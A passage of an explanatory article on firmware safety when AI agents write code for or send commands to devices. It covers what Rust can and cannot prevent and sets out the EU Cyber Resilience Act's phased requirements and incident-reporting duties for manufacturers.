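Rust is less certain to prevent a fault like the Surface's. The damage may have occurred because the controller received an empty message and used bytes left over from an earlier one. If Rust firmware treats each message as exactly the bytes received, reading the first byte of an empty message causes an error. If it instead copies every message into the same 32-byte buffer and reads all 32 bytes, it will use the old bytes without causing an error, because the program is allowed to read its own buffer.

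Rust also can't detect whether a valid command is harmful. A correctly formed request to store a wrong fan setting is memory-safe, and the controller will carry it out. Rust makes it fairly easy for a developer to list the permitted commands and the range of values for each one, but the developer still has to decide what belongs on the list. Abzarian describes changes to the firmware's language and structure, but not to the commands the controller accepts. The new firmware should have fewer exploitable bugs, but that doesn't justify giving an agent more freedom to guess at its commands.

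### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires some of these protections. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network, but excludes products covered by certain other laws, such as medical devices and cars. The law defines the manufacturer as whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. It makes no exception for code written by a supplier or an AI, so a company that sells a thermostat under its own name is responsible for the firmware its coding agent wrote.

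The requirements apply in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The law came into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the organisations that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining requirements, including those on design and updates |

From December 2027, manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix new ones without delay. They must support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later. Updates must normally be free. Where feasible, manufacturers must provide security fixes separately from new features.

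Other requirements, which apply where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows they are relevant, relate more closely to the problems agents cause. Products must protect programs, settings and commands from changes the user hasn't authorised, and must offer a way to return to their original state. Automatic security updates should be on by default, but users must be able to turn them off or postpone them. That option would have helped HP's customers, who had little chance to wait until others had tested the new BIOS.

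These rules set out what a product must achieve but leave the method open, so the law doesn't require two firmware copies, a watchdog or a physical button. A device might comply with the law even if it obeys a harmful command from its owner's agent, since the owner authorised the agent. The law is about cybersecurity, and it only partly covers honest mistakes by authorised users.

The reporting duty already applies, including to products sold before it began. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due a month after the second notice. Manufacturers report through one EU platform, which was live by 14 September 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA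 Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the reporting duty continues after support for a product ends, while the duty to fix vulnerabilities does not.

An accident like Darcy's would probably not count as an actively exploited vulnerability, because the law's definition requires a malicious actor. It might count as a severe incident if the flaw threatened important functions on other devices, but the wording is open to interpretation. Anyone, including the owner of a damaged laptop, can voluntarily report a vulnerability or a near miss. Voluntary reports may be the main way regulators hear of accidents caused by agents.
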